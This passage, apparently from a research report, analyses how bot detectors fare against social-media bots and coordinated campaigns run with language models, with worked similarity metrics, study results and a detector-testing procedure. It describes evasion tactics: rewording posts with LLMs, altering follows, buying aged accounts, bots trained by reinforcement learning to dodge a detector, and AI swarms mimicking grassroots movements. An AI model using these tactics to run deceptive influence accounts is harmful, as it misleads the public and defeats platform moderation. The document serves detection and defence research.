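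Katyal's experiment did not use a language model, either to act as a bot or to rewrite text. Katyal says no public, manually labeled dataset of confirmed AI-driven bots existed. The fox8-23 dataset comes close to that description, and it is evidence against Katyal's conclusion.

### Aged accounts

Most of the accounts Yang and Menczer found in the fox8 botnet were more than seven years old, older than the average human account in Katyal's data. They followed about two accounts per follower, which is close to the average of 1.5 for Katyal's human accounts and far from the average of 14.6 for the bots. Botometer used account age and follower counts among its features but still rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human-like.

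An operator who buys an old account gets its creation date, followers and earlier posts, but a detector can still measure how slowly the account has grown. The fox8 accounts, for example, gained an average of only 74 followers in seven years. However, many real people's accounts also grow very slowly because their owners joined, posted for a few weeks and lost interest.

Katyal accepts that someone who buys an account can get past the history model, and suggests looking for a break in the account's behaviour, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of political messaging. Katyal did not test this. A break is still worth looking for, although genuine users also take up politics and a seller can delete the old posts before the sale. A change of name can reveal a break, as it did with the Kenya Watchtower page on Facebook.

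Name changes are useful evidence on Twitter too, because each account keeps a permanent ID number even if its owner changes the handle. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) searched 54 million records of accounts that people had looked up on Botometer and found 7,879 accounts that had used the same handle as another account. Six of them passed seven handles around, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. In another case, 23 accounts took the same handle within five days, perhaps to keep a persona active after users had reported it.

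Each of these accounts might have looked normal on its own, because people change their handles for ordinary reasons. Moderators who record suspicious accounts should store each account's ID number, since its handle may later belong to a different account.

### Coordination detection, step by step

Pacheco and colleagues' method looks for accounts that behave more alike than independent users should, and it needs no labelled bots for training. The analyst first guesses what the operator makes the accounts do, such as retweeting the same posts, and then lists that action for every account in the dataset.

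Rare actions have to count for more, because it means nothing that two people both retweeted a celebrity. A standard weight for a post $k$ is

$$w_k = \ln\frac{N}{n_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts in the dataset and $n_k$ is the number that retweeted the post. If $R_i$ is the set of posts that account $i$ retweeted, the similarity of accounts $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k \in R_i \cap R_j} w_k^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in R_i} w_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k \in R_j} w_k^2}}$$

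The top of the fraction covers only the posts that both accounts retweeted. The result is 0 if they have none in common and 1 if their lists are identical.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 accounts, and three of them, run by Ana, Ben and Cleo, have retweeted four posts each.

| Post | Accounts that retweeted it | Weight | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm warning | 500 | 0.69 | Yes | | Yes |
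| Football result | 500 | 0.69 | Yes | | Yes |
| Film trailer | 500 | 0.69 | | Yes | |
| Election result | 500 | 0.69 | | Yes | |
| First advert for a new cryptocurrency | 5 | 5.30 | Yes | Yes | |
| Second advert for the same currency | 5 | 5.30 | Yes | Yes | |
| Chess puzzle | 5 | 5.30 | | | Yes |
| Bread recipe | 5 | 5.30 | | | Yes |

Ana has two posts in common with Ben and two with Cleo, so a simple count would treat both pairs alike. With the weights, Ana and Ben have a similarity of 0.98 because the posts they have in common are rare. Ana and Cleo have a similarity of 0.02, and Ben and Cleo have a similarity of 0.

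The analyst then keeps only the strongest links. For retweets, Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5%. They also left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, so Ana, Ben and Cleo would not have qualified. The remaining links join accounts into clusters, and a person reads what the accounts in each cluster posted. In this example, the cluster would contain Ana, Ben and probably the other three accounts that retweeted the adverts.

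The reading is essential because a percentage threshold leaves some links even if no accounts in the data are coordinating. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs. If every pair had something in common, keeping the top 0.5% would leave about 2,500 linked pairs. Pacheco and colleagues suggest shuffling the data at random many times to see how much similarity arises by chance, but they had not yet done so.

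### What the clusters contain

The same steps work with other actions. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a toolkit that can compare retweets, links, replies, and identical or similar text. Pacheco and colleagues used handles, retweets, images, hashtag sequences and posting times.

In tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, 315 accounts formed three clusters that kept posting the same images, sometimes slightly cropped or brightened. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. In tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria, grouping accounts by their retweets revealed one cluster that supported the organisation and one that opposed it. Grouping accounts by posting times revealed some that promoted cryptocurrencies together, apparently to drive up the price, but also a lot of ordinary spam.

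Coordinated accounts are not necessarily fake, though. The largest group identified through hashtags on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections had 404 accounts, all tweeting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message whenever somebody died from gun violence. It apparently did so on behalf of people who had signed up for it. Share buttons on news websites can cause the same confusion, since everyone who presses one posts identical words.

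Coordinated accounts are not necessarily automated. In two of the three cases where the researchers could calculate bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores. The method appeals to moderators mainly because it can find a hired employee who types every post, as long as other paid accounts do the same things.

### When every message is different

Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to reword their messages with a language model, and chose hashtags partly because a paraphrase would probably keep them. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested what happens when an operator varies more than the wording. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then added campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which messages belonged to each campaign.

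Detectors that look for identical text failed when the campaign reworded its messages. Those that look for shared links failed when it left the links out, and those that look for simultaneous posting failed when it spread the messages over time. Comparing messages by meaning still worked. A multilingual model converts each message into a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. This method detected campaigns that posted a lot, including translated ones, but missed those that posted little. It also wrongly flagged channels with some political views more often than channels with other views, so a moderator who relied on it would treat the two sides of a conflict unequally.

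Their data also show how much synchrony is normal. Half of all forwarded messages appeared within about two hours of the original, and a tenth within about two minutes. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels posted 10,201 messages about the region, ten times as many as on a typical day that summer. Hundreds of people may post about the same event in the same hour without coordinating.

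Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated version of Telegram, where a language model ran each channel, and all the detectors failed. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so a campaign did not stand out. This is a reason for caution about detectors tested only in simulations, which much of the research on AI-run networks uses.

### Do AI-run networks look natural?

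The pattern of who follows and answers whom may look artificial even when every post and profile is convincing. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, simulated 45,745 accounts that posted 77,037 tweets about an invented song contest, and compared them with figures from about 200 million real users. The simulated network consisted of separate star-shaped clusters, each with a few accounts at the centre. The connections around a real bot looked similar, while those around a real person were more tangled.

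The numerical comparison is less useful. The simulated accounts had the same average number of incoming and outgoing connections, and both averages were thousands of times lower than those of real people. Ng and Carley attribute the identical averages to the simulation's rule for choosing whom each account interacts with. The language model invented most of the personas and wrote the posts, but it did not choose the interactions. When the researchers relaxed the rule and made some interactions random, the network looked more like a real one, though its measurements still differed. A real operator would not have to follow the original rule.

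Bu and colleagues tried to give bots a realistic network of connections. Their system, GraphMind, used language models trained on the connections between real Twitter users to run 1,000 bots. In earlier simulated botnets, fewer than 2% of pairs of accounts were connected by any chain of follows. In GraphMind, 90% of pairs were within six steps of each other, at an average distance of 4.77, close to the average of 4.7 in real social networks.

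The researchers then mixed the bots with 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20 and tested detectors that use the network. They had trained these detectors on TwiBot-22. BotRGCN averages each account's features with those of its neighbours, and RGT and S-HGN work similarly. The table shows their accuracy on GraphMind and three older simulations.

| Simulated botnet | BotRGCN | RGT | S-HGN |
|---|---|---|---|
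| OASIS | 82.7% | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| BotSim | 89.9% | 82.3% | 87.7% |
| EvoBot | 88.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| GraphMind without its network training | 87.5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| GraphMind | 72.4% | 73.5% | 70.7% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because only the network training differs between them. That training lowered each detector's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. All three still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, and a larger language model lowered accuracy by only another two to four points.

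But GraphMind's bots had only one another to connect with. The human accounts came from a dataset collected years earlier, so no real person decided whether to follow the bots. An operator can make a group of bots follow one another in any pattern, but the group will still have few outside followers unless it buys or earns them. A detector could use this by looking at the links between a suspicious group and everyone else. Bu and colleagues' results weaken the claim that the links within AI-run networks look unnatural, but not the claim that a language model can't make strangers follow an account.

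### Adding up weak text scores

Text detectors can also be useful against coordinated accounts, even when they are too unreliable to judge a single post. They may show that an unusually high number of posts on one topic in the same hour look AI-written.

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts to simulate campaigns. Several detectors scored each message, and one based on the language model RoBERTa did best. Grimme then combined the scores in three ways, by user, by period and by topic, and the simulated campaigns showed up clearly.

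An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI-written posts and 20% of human ones, and that people write 1,000 posts about a topic in an hour. If a campaign adds 100 AI-written posts, the detector will flag about 260 of the 1,100. If people had written all 1,100, it would have flagged about 220, give or take 13. The excess of 40 is three times the usual variation, so an analyst would notice it, even though 200 of the 260 flagged posts are by genuine users. A campaign of ten posts would produce an excess of only about four, which an analyst couldn't distinguish from the usual variation.

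Volume therefore matters more than the quality of the detector. *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) had similarly found that unreliable classifiers could reveal a campaign as long as it spread a large amount of AI text at once. Campaigns that post little at once escape this method, as they escaped the comparison of meaning on Telegram.

The calculation assumes that the detector's usual 20% stays the same from hour to hour, but it will change when a different group of people joins the conversation or when more genuine users start to write with AI. Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI text, along with coordinated activity across users and topics. Nobody knows which of those posts came from a campaign, whereas this was known for the simulated campaigns. Some of the growth probably came from ordinary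 people using chatbots.

### The swarm argument

All these methods need the operator's accounts to have something in common. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, that AI could remove much of what the accounts share. They describe a "swarm" of AI agents, each with a lasting identity and memory, that work towards a shared goal with little human supervision and adjust to people's reactions.

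Coordination detectors flag accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Accounts in older botnets behaved alike because one script ran them all, and writing a different script for each would have been too much work. An AI swarm threatens this method because it can give every account its own tone, photo, slang and daily rhythm with almost no extra work. Schroeder and colleagues add that operators could train a swarm to imitate the statistical patterns of a genuine grassroots movement. Detectors would then either miss the swarm or flag real movements too.

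*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* explains why earlier astroturfing campaigns, which pose as grassroots movements, were so easy to recognise. The people who work on them are paid, don't much care about the cause, and put little effort into making their accounts different. This supports the swarm argument, since software can vary accounts without needing motivation. But the study's other reason is that any information campaign has to coordinate its messages, and AI doesn't change that.

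In the worked example, Ana and Ben could reduce their similarity to 0 if Ana retweeted only the first advert and Ben only the second, but each advert would then lose a retweet. An operator with 1,000 accounts who never lets two of them retweet the same post can give any post only one extra retweet. An operator who wants to push a post up the rankings therefore has to have many accounts retweet it, which creates similarity that a coordination detector can measure. Accounts used for persuasion can avoid this similarity because each can talk to different people in different words. The comments that the University of Zurich team posted on Reddit worked like this and gave a coordination detector little to compare.

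AI agents may also coordinate in ways that expose them to detection. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a network of 50 users, ten of them agents instructed to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version the agents knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their allies were, and in a third they met regularly to vote on strategy. Once they knew their allies, they shared the same posts more often, wrote more similar messages and formed a denser network. Knowing their allies led to almost as much coordination as voting did. Coordination detectors look for these patterns, which the agents produced without being told to. However, the agents weren't told to avoid detection, so the experiment provides little evidence about operators who try to hide coordination.

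In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, though the components were improving quickly. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a swarm that worked as described would be hard to find.

The *Science* article still recommends constant monitoring for unusual coordination as the first line of defence. One of its authors, Filippo Menczer, helped develop Pacheco and colleagues' method. The aim is to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered, since the authors don't expect to stop them all. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the target of this monitoring as "statistically unlikely consensus".

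An unlikely consensus is hard to define. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports a simulation in which 80 AI agents that argued against capitalism raised the share of opponents by 33%, while each message looked natural. An analyst would see the shift in opinion, but real opinion also shifts, sometimes within a day. To call a consensus unlikely, the analyst needs to know what people would have said without the AI agents.

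### What only the platform can see

An outsider has to infer from public behaviour whether two accounts have the same operator. The platform may be able to see this directly, because it knows which device, network address and phone number each account used. Language models don't disguise these. *Social diffusion sources can escape detection* argues more generally that someone who spreads information on Facebook or Twitter can hide from other observers, but not from administrators with access to the activity logs.

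The platform also has complete records that outsiders see only in part. Pacheco and colleagues could follow handle changes only for accounts that people had looked up on Botometer at least ten times, whereas Twitter had the whole history. A platform can also check whether an old account began logging in from another country in the week its posts changed subject, which would be much better evidence that the account was sold than the posts alone.

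Outsiders now have trouble getting even the public part of this data. X charges for each post they collect, and they need ordinary users' posts as well as suspects' to work out which actions are rare. Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on the accounts it removes, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to add campaigns of their own.

In August 2026, X said it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. About 200 of the accounts had posted against AI data centres. A researcher who collected every public post on that subject could have found at most those 200, and would have had no reason to look at the rest.

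## How far accuracy falls when bots use generated content

Published estimates of how much accuracy bot detectors lose when bots use AI-generated content range from nothing to more than a third. They vary because researchers test different signals against different bots, and because some give the loss in percentage points and others as a share of the original score. If a detector's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, it has lost 20 points, or 25% of its original score. If half the accounts in the test are bots, guessing would score 50%, so the detector's advantage over guessing has fallen by two-thirds, from 30 points to 10.

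### Three ways to measure the fall

In a rewriting test, researchers have a language model reword known bots' posts and then run the detector again. Everything else about the accounts stays the same, so any change in the verdicts comes from the new wording. But the bots are old, and rewording their posts doesn't update their behavior. A bot that retweeted the same politician every few minutes in 2020 still does so in the test, whereas an operator who had a language model from the start might have run the account quite differently.

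Researchers can also simulate bots by having a language model run accounts alongside those of real users. They know for certain which accounts are bots, and can study replies, timing and profiles as well as wording. But a detector may learn some quirk of the simulation that real bots don't share.

Bots found in the wild, such as the fox8 botnet, show what real operators do, but researchers mostly find the careless ones and can't be sure of every label. They also have no earlier version of the same bots for comparison, so a detector's low score may be due to a different platform, subject or year rather than generated content. Tests on simulated bots have this problem too.

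The result also depends on whether researchers retrain the detector on the new bots. A test without retraining shows how well the detector works when a new kind of bot first appears. Retraining usually raises the score and shows whether a detector can still learn to tell those bots from people, but the higher score is only relevant to someone who already has labelled examples of them.

### What the 29.6% figure measures

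The most quoted estimate comes from the abstract of *What Does the Bot Say?*, which reports that manipulation guided by a language model lowered detectors' performance by up to 29.6%. That figure is the relative drop in one detector's F1, which fell 22.7 points, from 0.766 to 0.539, after a language model changed which accounts the bots followed but left their posts unchanged.

Feng and colleagues used LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT to edit bots from the TwiBot-20 dataset. Of the four ways they tried to reword the posts, the most effective used another classifier's scores as feedback. They also added follows, removed them, or did both, in some tests alongside rewording. GPT-4 rated most of the reworded posts as similar in content to the originals. This check matters because a bot that avoids detection by dropping its message is no use to its operator.

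BotRGCN, the detector that lost 29.6%, also uses data on the accounts around a suspect, so a change in follows affects it directly. Rewording lowered its accuracy much less, from 73.7% to 70.2% at worst. When LLaMA did the rewording, BotRGCN's F1 rose slightly, to between 0.779 and 0.788.

The 29.6% loss is also the largest for any detector in the study. When ChatGPT chose which follows to add and remove, BotRGCN's F1 fell only to 0.685, a relative loss of 10.6%. Most of the drop in its accuracy came from removing follows, while adding them lowered it by at most 2.2 points. Before any edits, BotRGCN's accuracy was already only 73.7%, compared with 84.6% in the paper that introduced it.

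A news article from the University of Washington, where the study's lead author worked, makes the misreading more likely. It says the strategies, "particularly rewriting the bots' posts", made detectors as much as 30% less effective. For the detector with that loss, the published results suggest that rewriting posts was not the main cause.

### How much rewriting alone costs

Rewording should do more harm to a detector that relies on text. The study treats BotPercent as such a detector because changes to follows did not affect it. After rewording, its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 64.9%, but its F1 fell only from 0.731 to 0.699. The small fall in F1 is not reassuring, because 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots, so a detector that flagged every account would have an F1 of 0.72.

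The falls in accuracy and F1 are also hard to reconcile. If the detector classifies each account separately, rewording a bot's posts can't change how it classifies genuine accounts. All the lost accuracy must then come from bots that the detector now misses, and that many more missed bots would have lowered F1 to about 0.56.

BotPercent's reported scores before the edits, 75.5% accuracy and 0.731 F1, may be wrong. They are identical to the scores of another detector, RoBERTa, in the study's main comparison, where BotPercent scored 84.5% and 0.865. If those are the right starting scores, rewording lowered BotPercent's accuracy by 19.6 points instead of 10.6, although they don't fit the F1 reported after rewording either. Rewording probably hurt this detector, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

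Averaged over all the edits, BotPercent lost 10.9% of its original accuracy (8.2 percentage points) and BotRGCN lost 7.7% (5.7 points). An ensemble of detectors that Feng and colleagues built from ChatGPT lost the least. Its published results average out to a loss of 2.6% (2.35 points), so the reported figure of 2.3% seems to be in points rather than relative to its original accuracy.

The ensemble consists of five versions of ChatGPT that vote on each account. Feng and colleagues trained them on only 1,000 labelled accounts. The ensemble's accuracy was 89.9% before the edits and fell to 85.0% at worst. Edits by ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average, and edits by LLaMA lowered it by 3.0. Feng and colleagues suggest that a language model may recognise traces of its own writing. The drops were probably also limited because four of the five versions use profile data, such as follower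 counts, which the edits didn't change.

The edits also made the ChatGPT-based detectors' confidence less reliable. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.2 before the edits, so verdicts given with 90% confidence might be right only 70% of the time. Combining rewording with changes to follows increased the error by an average of 28.4%, to roughly 0.26. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) found that bots can mislead language-model detectors more severely, though an ensemble recovered about 86% accuracy with about 13% false positives.

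### Simulated bots on Reddit

*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents BotSim-24, a dataset of 1,907 real users from six Reddit news communities and 1,000 simulated bots. The real users' activity spans June 2023 to June 2024. GPT-4o mini ran the bots, which spread false claims about Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and also discussed other news. The bots imitated real users' posting rates and other activity figures.

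The BotSim-24 paper reports how 11 detectors performed when trained and tested on its dataset, and compares the results with those on five older datasets. Text was the least useful signal. The accuracy of a classifier that combined RoBERTa's analysis of the text with account data fell from 85.1% on TwiBot-20 to 67.6% on BotSim-24, where labelling every account human would score 65.6%. Its F1 fell from 0.870 to 0.305. A text-only classifier scored 50.8% on BotSim-24. The best detector that used account data without text fell less, from 85.7% to 77.5%.

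BotRGCN scored 89.9% on the simulated bots, up from 86.8% on the old ones. Part of its success comes from the way the researchers built the dataset. They collected the real users' comments before creating the bots, so the bots reply to people but never get replies from them. A detector that uses the network can learn this difference, which would be less pronounced on a real platform.

To test this, Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links at random, so that some people appeared to reply to bots. As they reversed more links, detection got worse at first and then better, because the reversed links formed a new pattern for the detectors to learn. In samples from three real datasets, links from people to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of the total. Many real bots therefore get little attention from people, but a bot that gets plenty of replies from people would be harder for a network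 detector to find.

Off-the-shelf language models also did poorly at classifying the text. GPT-4 classified 39% of the accounts correctly without examples and 71% with five. These results are consistent with the ChatGPT ensemble's, since those detectors had further training and profile data.

The drop in accuracy from TwiBot-20 to BotSim-24 partly reflects differences between the datasets other than the use of AI. They come from different platforms and provide different account features. TwiBot-20 also has about four times as many labelled accounts, which gives a detector more to learn from.

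### Why a later detector scored 97.5%

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported that TRACE-Bot was 97.5% accurate on BotSim-24 and 98.5% accurate on fox8-23. TRACE-Bot uses GPT-2 to analyse the text in an account's profile. A second part of the program looks at numerical profile data, scores from two AI-text detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT, and the order in which the account posts, reposts and replies.

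The researchers trained a separate version of the detector on each dataset and tested it on other accounts from the same dataset. They did not test whether a version trained on fox8-23 could find the bots in BotSim-24, so these scores may not mean that AI-driven bots are easy to detect.

They did test which data the detector needed. The table shows its accuracy with different inputs.

| Data used | fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
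|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Order of posts, reposts and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Everything except the profile | 92.8% | 78.3% |

A detector using only profile information did as well as the full detector on fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24, so the AI-text scores contributed little to the headline results. In fox8-23, the bots belong to one botnet whose profiles often mention cryptocurrency, while the genuine accounts come from four older collections. In BotSim-24, a language model invented the bots' names and descriptions. A classifier can learn what one operator's profiles have in common without learning to recognize another operator's. Such a classifier can still help a moderator who has found part of a botnet find the rest.

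Wang and colleagues also retrained several older detectors, and their results show that accuracy depends heavily on the set-up. Their best version of BotRGCN scored 69.2% on BotSim-24, compared with 89.9% in Qiao and colleagues' test. They also list 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots in BotSim-24, almost exactly the reverse of the original numbers, so they may have swapped the labels. A swap alone would not change the accuracy, but the recall they report for bots would actually be recall for genuine users.

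### Bots that learn to avoid a detector

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) covers bots trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn rewards. The bots gained rewards for attracting followers and changing the sentiment of people's posts, and lost rewards when a detector suspended an account. They adapted their behaviour, such as when to post, follow, like or stay inactive, so the study measures a different threat from rewritten text.

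The data come from a five-day experiment, published in 2025, on a research platform called DartPost. The organisers recruited 225 people in the United States, 86 of whom actively took part, and added 80 bots in four campaigns. One campaign promoted a wealth tax, and another promoted the safety of genetically modified food. The bots had trained against RFS, a random forest that uses account and behaviour data.

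The researchers first tested detectors that had not been trained on data from DartPost. BotBuster, which combines several specialised models, had an F1 of 0.856 on TwiBot-20 but 0.582 on the adaptive bots. RFS fell from 0.801 to 0.559. The published scores imply that about half the accounts in the test were bots, so the detectors' accuracy of 55.8% and 47.4% was close to what guessing would achieve. Bots made up only 80 of the experiment's 305 accounts, but the figures for human judges, for example, fit a test of 166 accounts, made up of the 80 bots and the 86 active participants.

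The bots' adaptation probably explains only part of the fall in accuracy. They had learned to evade RFS, so its accuracy should have fallen much more than BotBuster's, but BotBuster's fell slightly more. Both detectors were also applied to an unfamiliar platform with different users, which could account for much of the fall.

Another version of RFS, trained on an older dataset, had the highest F1 of all the detectors, 0.678, because it labeled every account a bot.

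After retraining on accounts from DartPost, RFS reached an F1 of 0.723 and 71.9% accuracy, while BotBuster reached an F1 of 0.606 and 60.5% accuracy. The adaptive bots still behaved differently enough from people for RFS to learn the difference, but a platform would need labelled examples of these bots to retrain it.

### Adding human judges

Participants in the same experiment reported accounts they suspected of being bots. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those with two reports and 86% of those with four. But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. The participants received no feedback and did not improve over the five days.

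When the researchers gave more weight to the reports of better judges, the group's verdicts were 64.5% accurate, with 67.2% precision and 51.3% recall. When every report counted equally, accuracy was 58.4%. The researchers based the weights on how well participants did in this experiment, but a platform would have to estimate that from earlier cases.

The participants and the detectors agreed little more often than they would by chance, so combining them seemed promising. The best combination of retrained detectors had an accuracy of 77.7%, and adding human reports raised it to 79.5%. If that test also used 166 accounts, the combination with human reports classified three more accounts correctly. Precision rose from 83.1% to 87.1%, while recall stayed at 67.5%.

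La Gatta and colleagues report a higher F1, 0.801, for another way of combining people and detectors. That figure must be wrong, because they give the same method a precision of 0.741 and a recall of 0.746, and F1 can't be higher than the average of the two. The highest F1 for any combination is therefore 0.761, for the one with 79.5% accuracy.

Human reports may be more useful as training data. Retraining the detectors each day on accounts that participants had reported raised F1 by up to 20% for detectors first trained on TwiBot-20. It lowered F1 on some early days, when there were few reports or many were wrong. Retraining the detectors on their own most confident predictions helped little, with changes ranging from a loss of 6.8% to a gain of 2.9%.

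### The results together

The table includes two text classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues tested on single posts by accounts in fox8-23. "Clean" means the score on ordinary data before the edits, or on an older or more familiar dataset. For the rewriting tests, "after" is the lowest score from any rewording method. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a point is 0.01.

| Detector | Kind of test | Data year | Clean score | Score after | Points lost | Relative loss | Retrained? |
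|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotPercent | Reworded posts | 2020 | Accuracy 0.755, doubtful | 0.649 | 10.6 | 14.0% | No |
| BotRGCN | Reworded posts | 2020 | Accuracy 0.737 | 0.702 | 3.5 | 4.7% | No |
| BotRGCN | Changed follows | 2020 | F1 0.766 | 0.539 | 22.7 | 29.6% | No |
| ChatGPT ensemble | Reworded posts | 2020 | Accuracy 0.899 | 0.850 | 4.9 | 5.5% | No |
| RoBERTa with account data | Simulated bots | 2023–24 | Accuracy 0.851 | 0.676 | 17.5 | 20.6% | Yes |
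| BotRGCN | Simulated bots | 2023–24 | Accuracy 0.868 | 0.899 | Gained 3.1 | Gained 3.6% | Yes |
| TRACE-Bot | Simulated bots | 2023–24 | None | Accuracy 0.975 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| BotBuster | Adaptive bots | Published 2025 | F1 0.856 | 0.582 | 27.4 | 32.0% | No |
| RFS | Adaptive bots | Published 2025 | F1 0.801 | 0.559 | 24.2 | 30.2% | No |
| RFS | Adaptive bots | Published 2025 | F1 0.801 | 0.723 | 7.8 | 9.7% | Yes |
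| OSM-Det | Bots found in the wild | 2022–23 | AUC 0.999 | 0.620 | 37.9 | 37.9% | No |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | Bots found in the wild | 2022–23 | AUC 0.969 | 0.714 | 25.5 | 26.3% | No |
| TRACE-Bot | Bots found in the wild | 2022–23 | None | Accuracy 0.985 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The rows are only roughly comparable because accuracy, F1 and AUC don't fall at the same rate. The tests that only rewrite the text show the smallest losses, at most 10.6 points unless BotPercent's clean score is wrong. Rewriting the text doesn't lower the score of a detector that doesn't use it.

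Detectors lose the most accuracy when they are tested on an unfamiliar dataset without retraining. The platform, users and year in these tests change along with the bots, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss is due to AI. But the tests are closer to real moderation, because moderators also face all these changes at once.

### Did the clean scores mean much?

The fall from 0.85 to 0.60 is alarming only if the 0.85 measured an ability to recognise bots in general. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that it did. They trained decision trees that classify an account using at most four yes-or-no questions, and compared them with the best published detector for each dataset.

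Checking only whether Twitter had verified an account was enough to reach 82% accuracy and an F1 of 0.86 on TwiBot-20. That is better than the clean scores of both BotPercent and BotRGCN in the rewriting experiment. It works partly because the dataset's makers automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

Checking whether an account is verified would also have been just as accurate in the rewriting test, because rewording text doesn't remove a verification badge. A detector can therefore seem robust to AI-generated text simply because it relies on a peculiarity of the dataset.

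In the Cresci-2017 dataset, a single test, such as whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake", can separate bots from people with 98% accuracy. The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account had contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes.

Hays and colleagues then trained random forests on all but one of their datasets and tested them on the remaining one. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. With TwiBot-20 left out, the forest scored 78% on accounts from the datasets it had trained on but only 55% on TwiBot-20. Forests scored much higher on some left-out datasets, such as 84% on Cresci-2017, but these shared data or collection methods with the training sets.

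The forests used only basic account data, so a more elaborate detector might transfer better. But the 23-point fall between older datasets is about as large as most of the falls in the comparison table, and language models did not cause it. Many detectors were already unreliable on unfamiliar accounts before ChatGPT, but the benchmark results didn't show it.

### How to test a detector

A moderator or researcher can combine the strengths of these experiments in a test on accounts from their own platform.

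1. **Collect recent accounts.** Use a few hundred confirmed fakes and a few hundred genuine accounts from the place where the detector will work. Confirm the labels with evidence that the detector doesn't use, such as login records or the operator's own admission. Otherwise the test may only measure how closely the detector agrees with whoever labelled the accounts.

2. **Include difficult genuine users.** A random sample contains many quiet accounts that no detector would mistake for bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends adding genuine users who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination. Genuine users who write with AI belong in the sample too.

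3. **Try a simple rule.** Check how well one or two questions separate the groups, such as whether the account is less than a year old. If the detector hardly does better, either the sample is too easy or the detector has learned little else.

4. **Fix the detector and its threshold, then record its errors.** Write down the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine accounts wrongly flagged, separately. F1 can look respectable even when a detector flags everyone.

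5. **Reword the posts.** Use at least two language models, preferably including one that is new to the detector, and have somebody check that the posts still carry the same message. Reword the genuine users' posts as well. If the detector then flags more of the genuine users, it is reacting to AI text and not to fakes.

6. **Compare each account with itself.** Suppose the detector catches 160 of 200 fakes before rewording and 140 afterwards, having newly missed 28 and newly caught 8. The loss is 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points either way. With 50 fakes and the same proportions, the margin would be about 11 points, so the loss might be due to chance.

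7. **Remove one kind of data at a time.** Run versions without the profile, the text, the history and the network. If accuracy drops sharply without one of them, as TRACE-Bot's did on BotSim-24 without the profile, the next operator may defeat the detector by changing that kind of data.

8. **Leave out a whole botnet.** Train on some fake networks and test on one that the detector has never seen, ideally the most recent. Splitting the accounts of a single botnet between training and testing makes the task too easy.

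9. **Retrain and test again.** Add examples of the new bots to the training data, then test on yet another botnet. Keep the scores from before and after retraining, because the earlier one is the better guide to how the detector will do when the next unfamiliar botnet appears.

Feng and colleagues' results also suggest a separate test for any detector that uses the network: changing some of the accounts the fakes follow, which operators control directly, while leaving the fakes' followers the same. As BotRGCN's results show, a detector's score on reworded posts would not reveal a weakness to changed follows.

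## From a score to a decision

A detector can catch most fakes, rarely flag a genuine user, and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. This happens when genuine users far outnumber fakes, because even the small share of genuine users it flags can outnumber the fakes it catches.

### Precision and the base rate

If $r$ is the detector's recall, $f$ its false positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate, then

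$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

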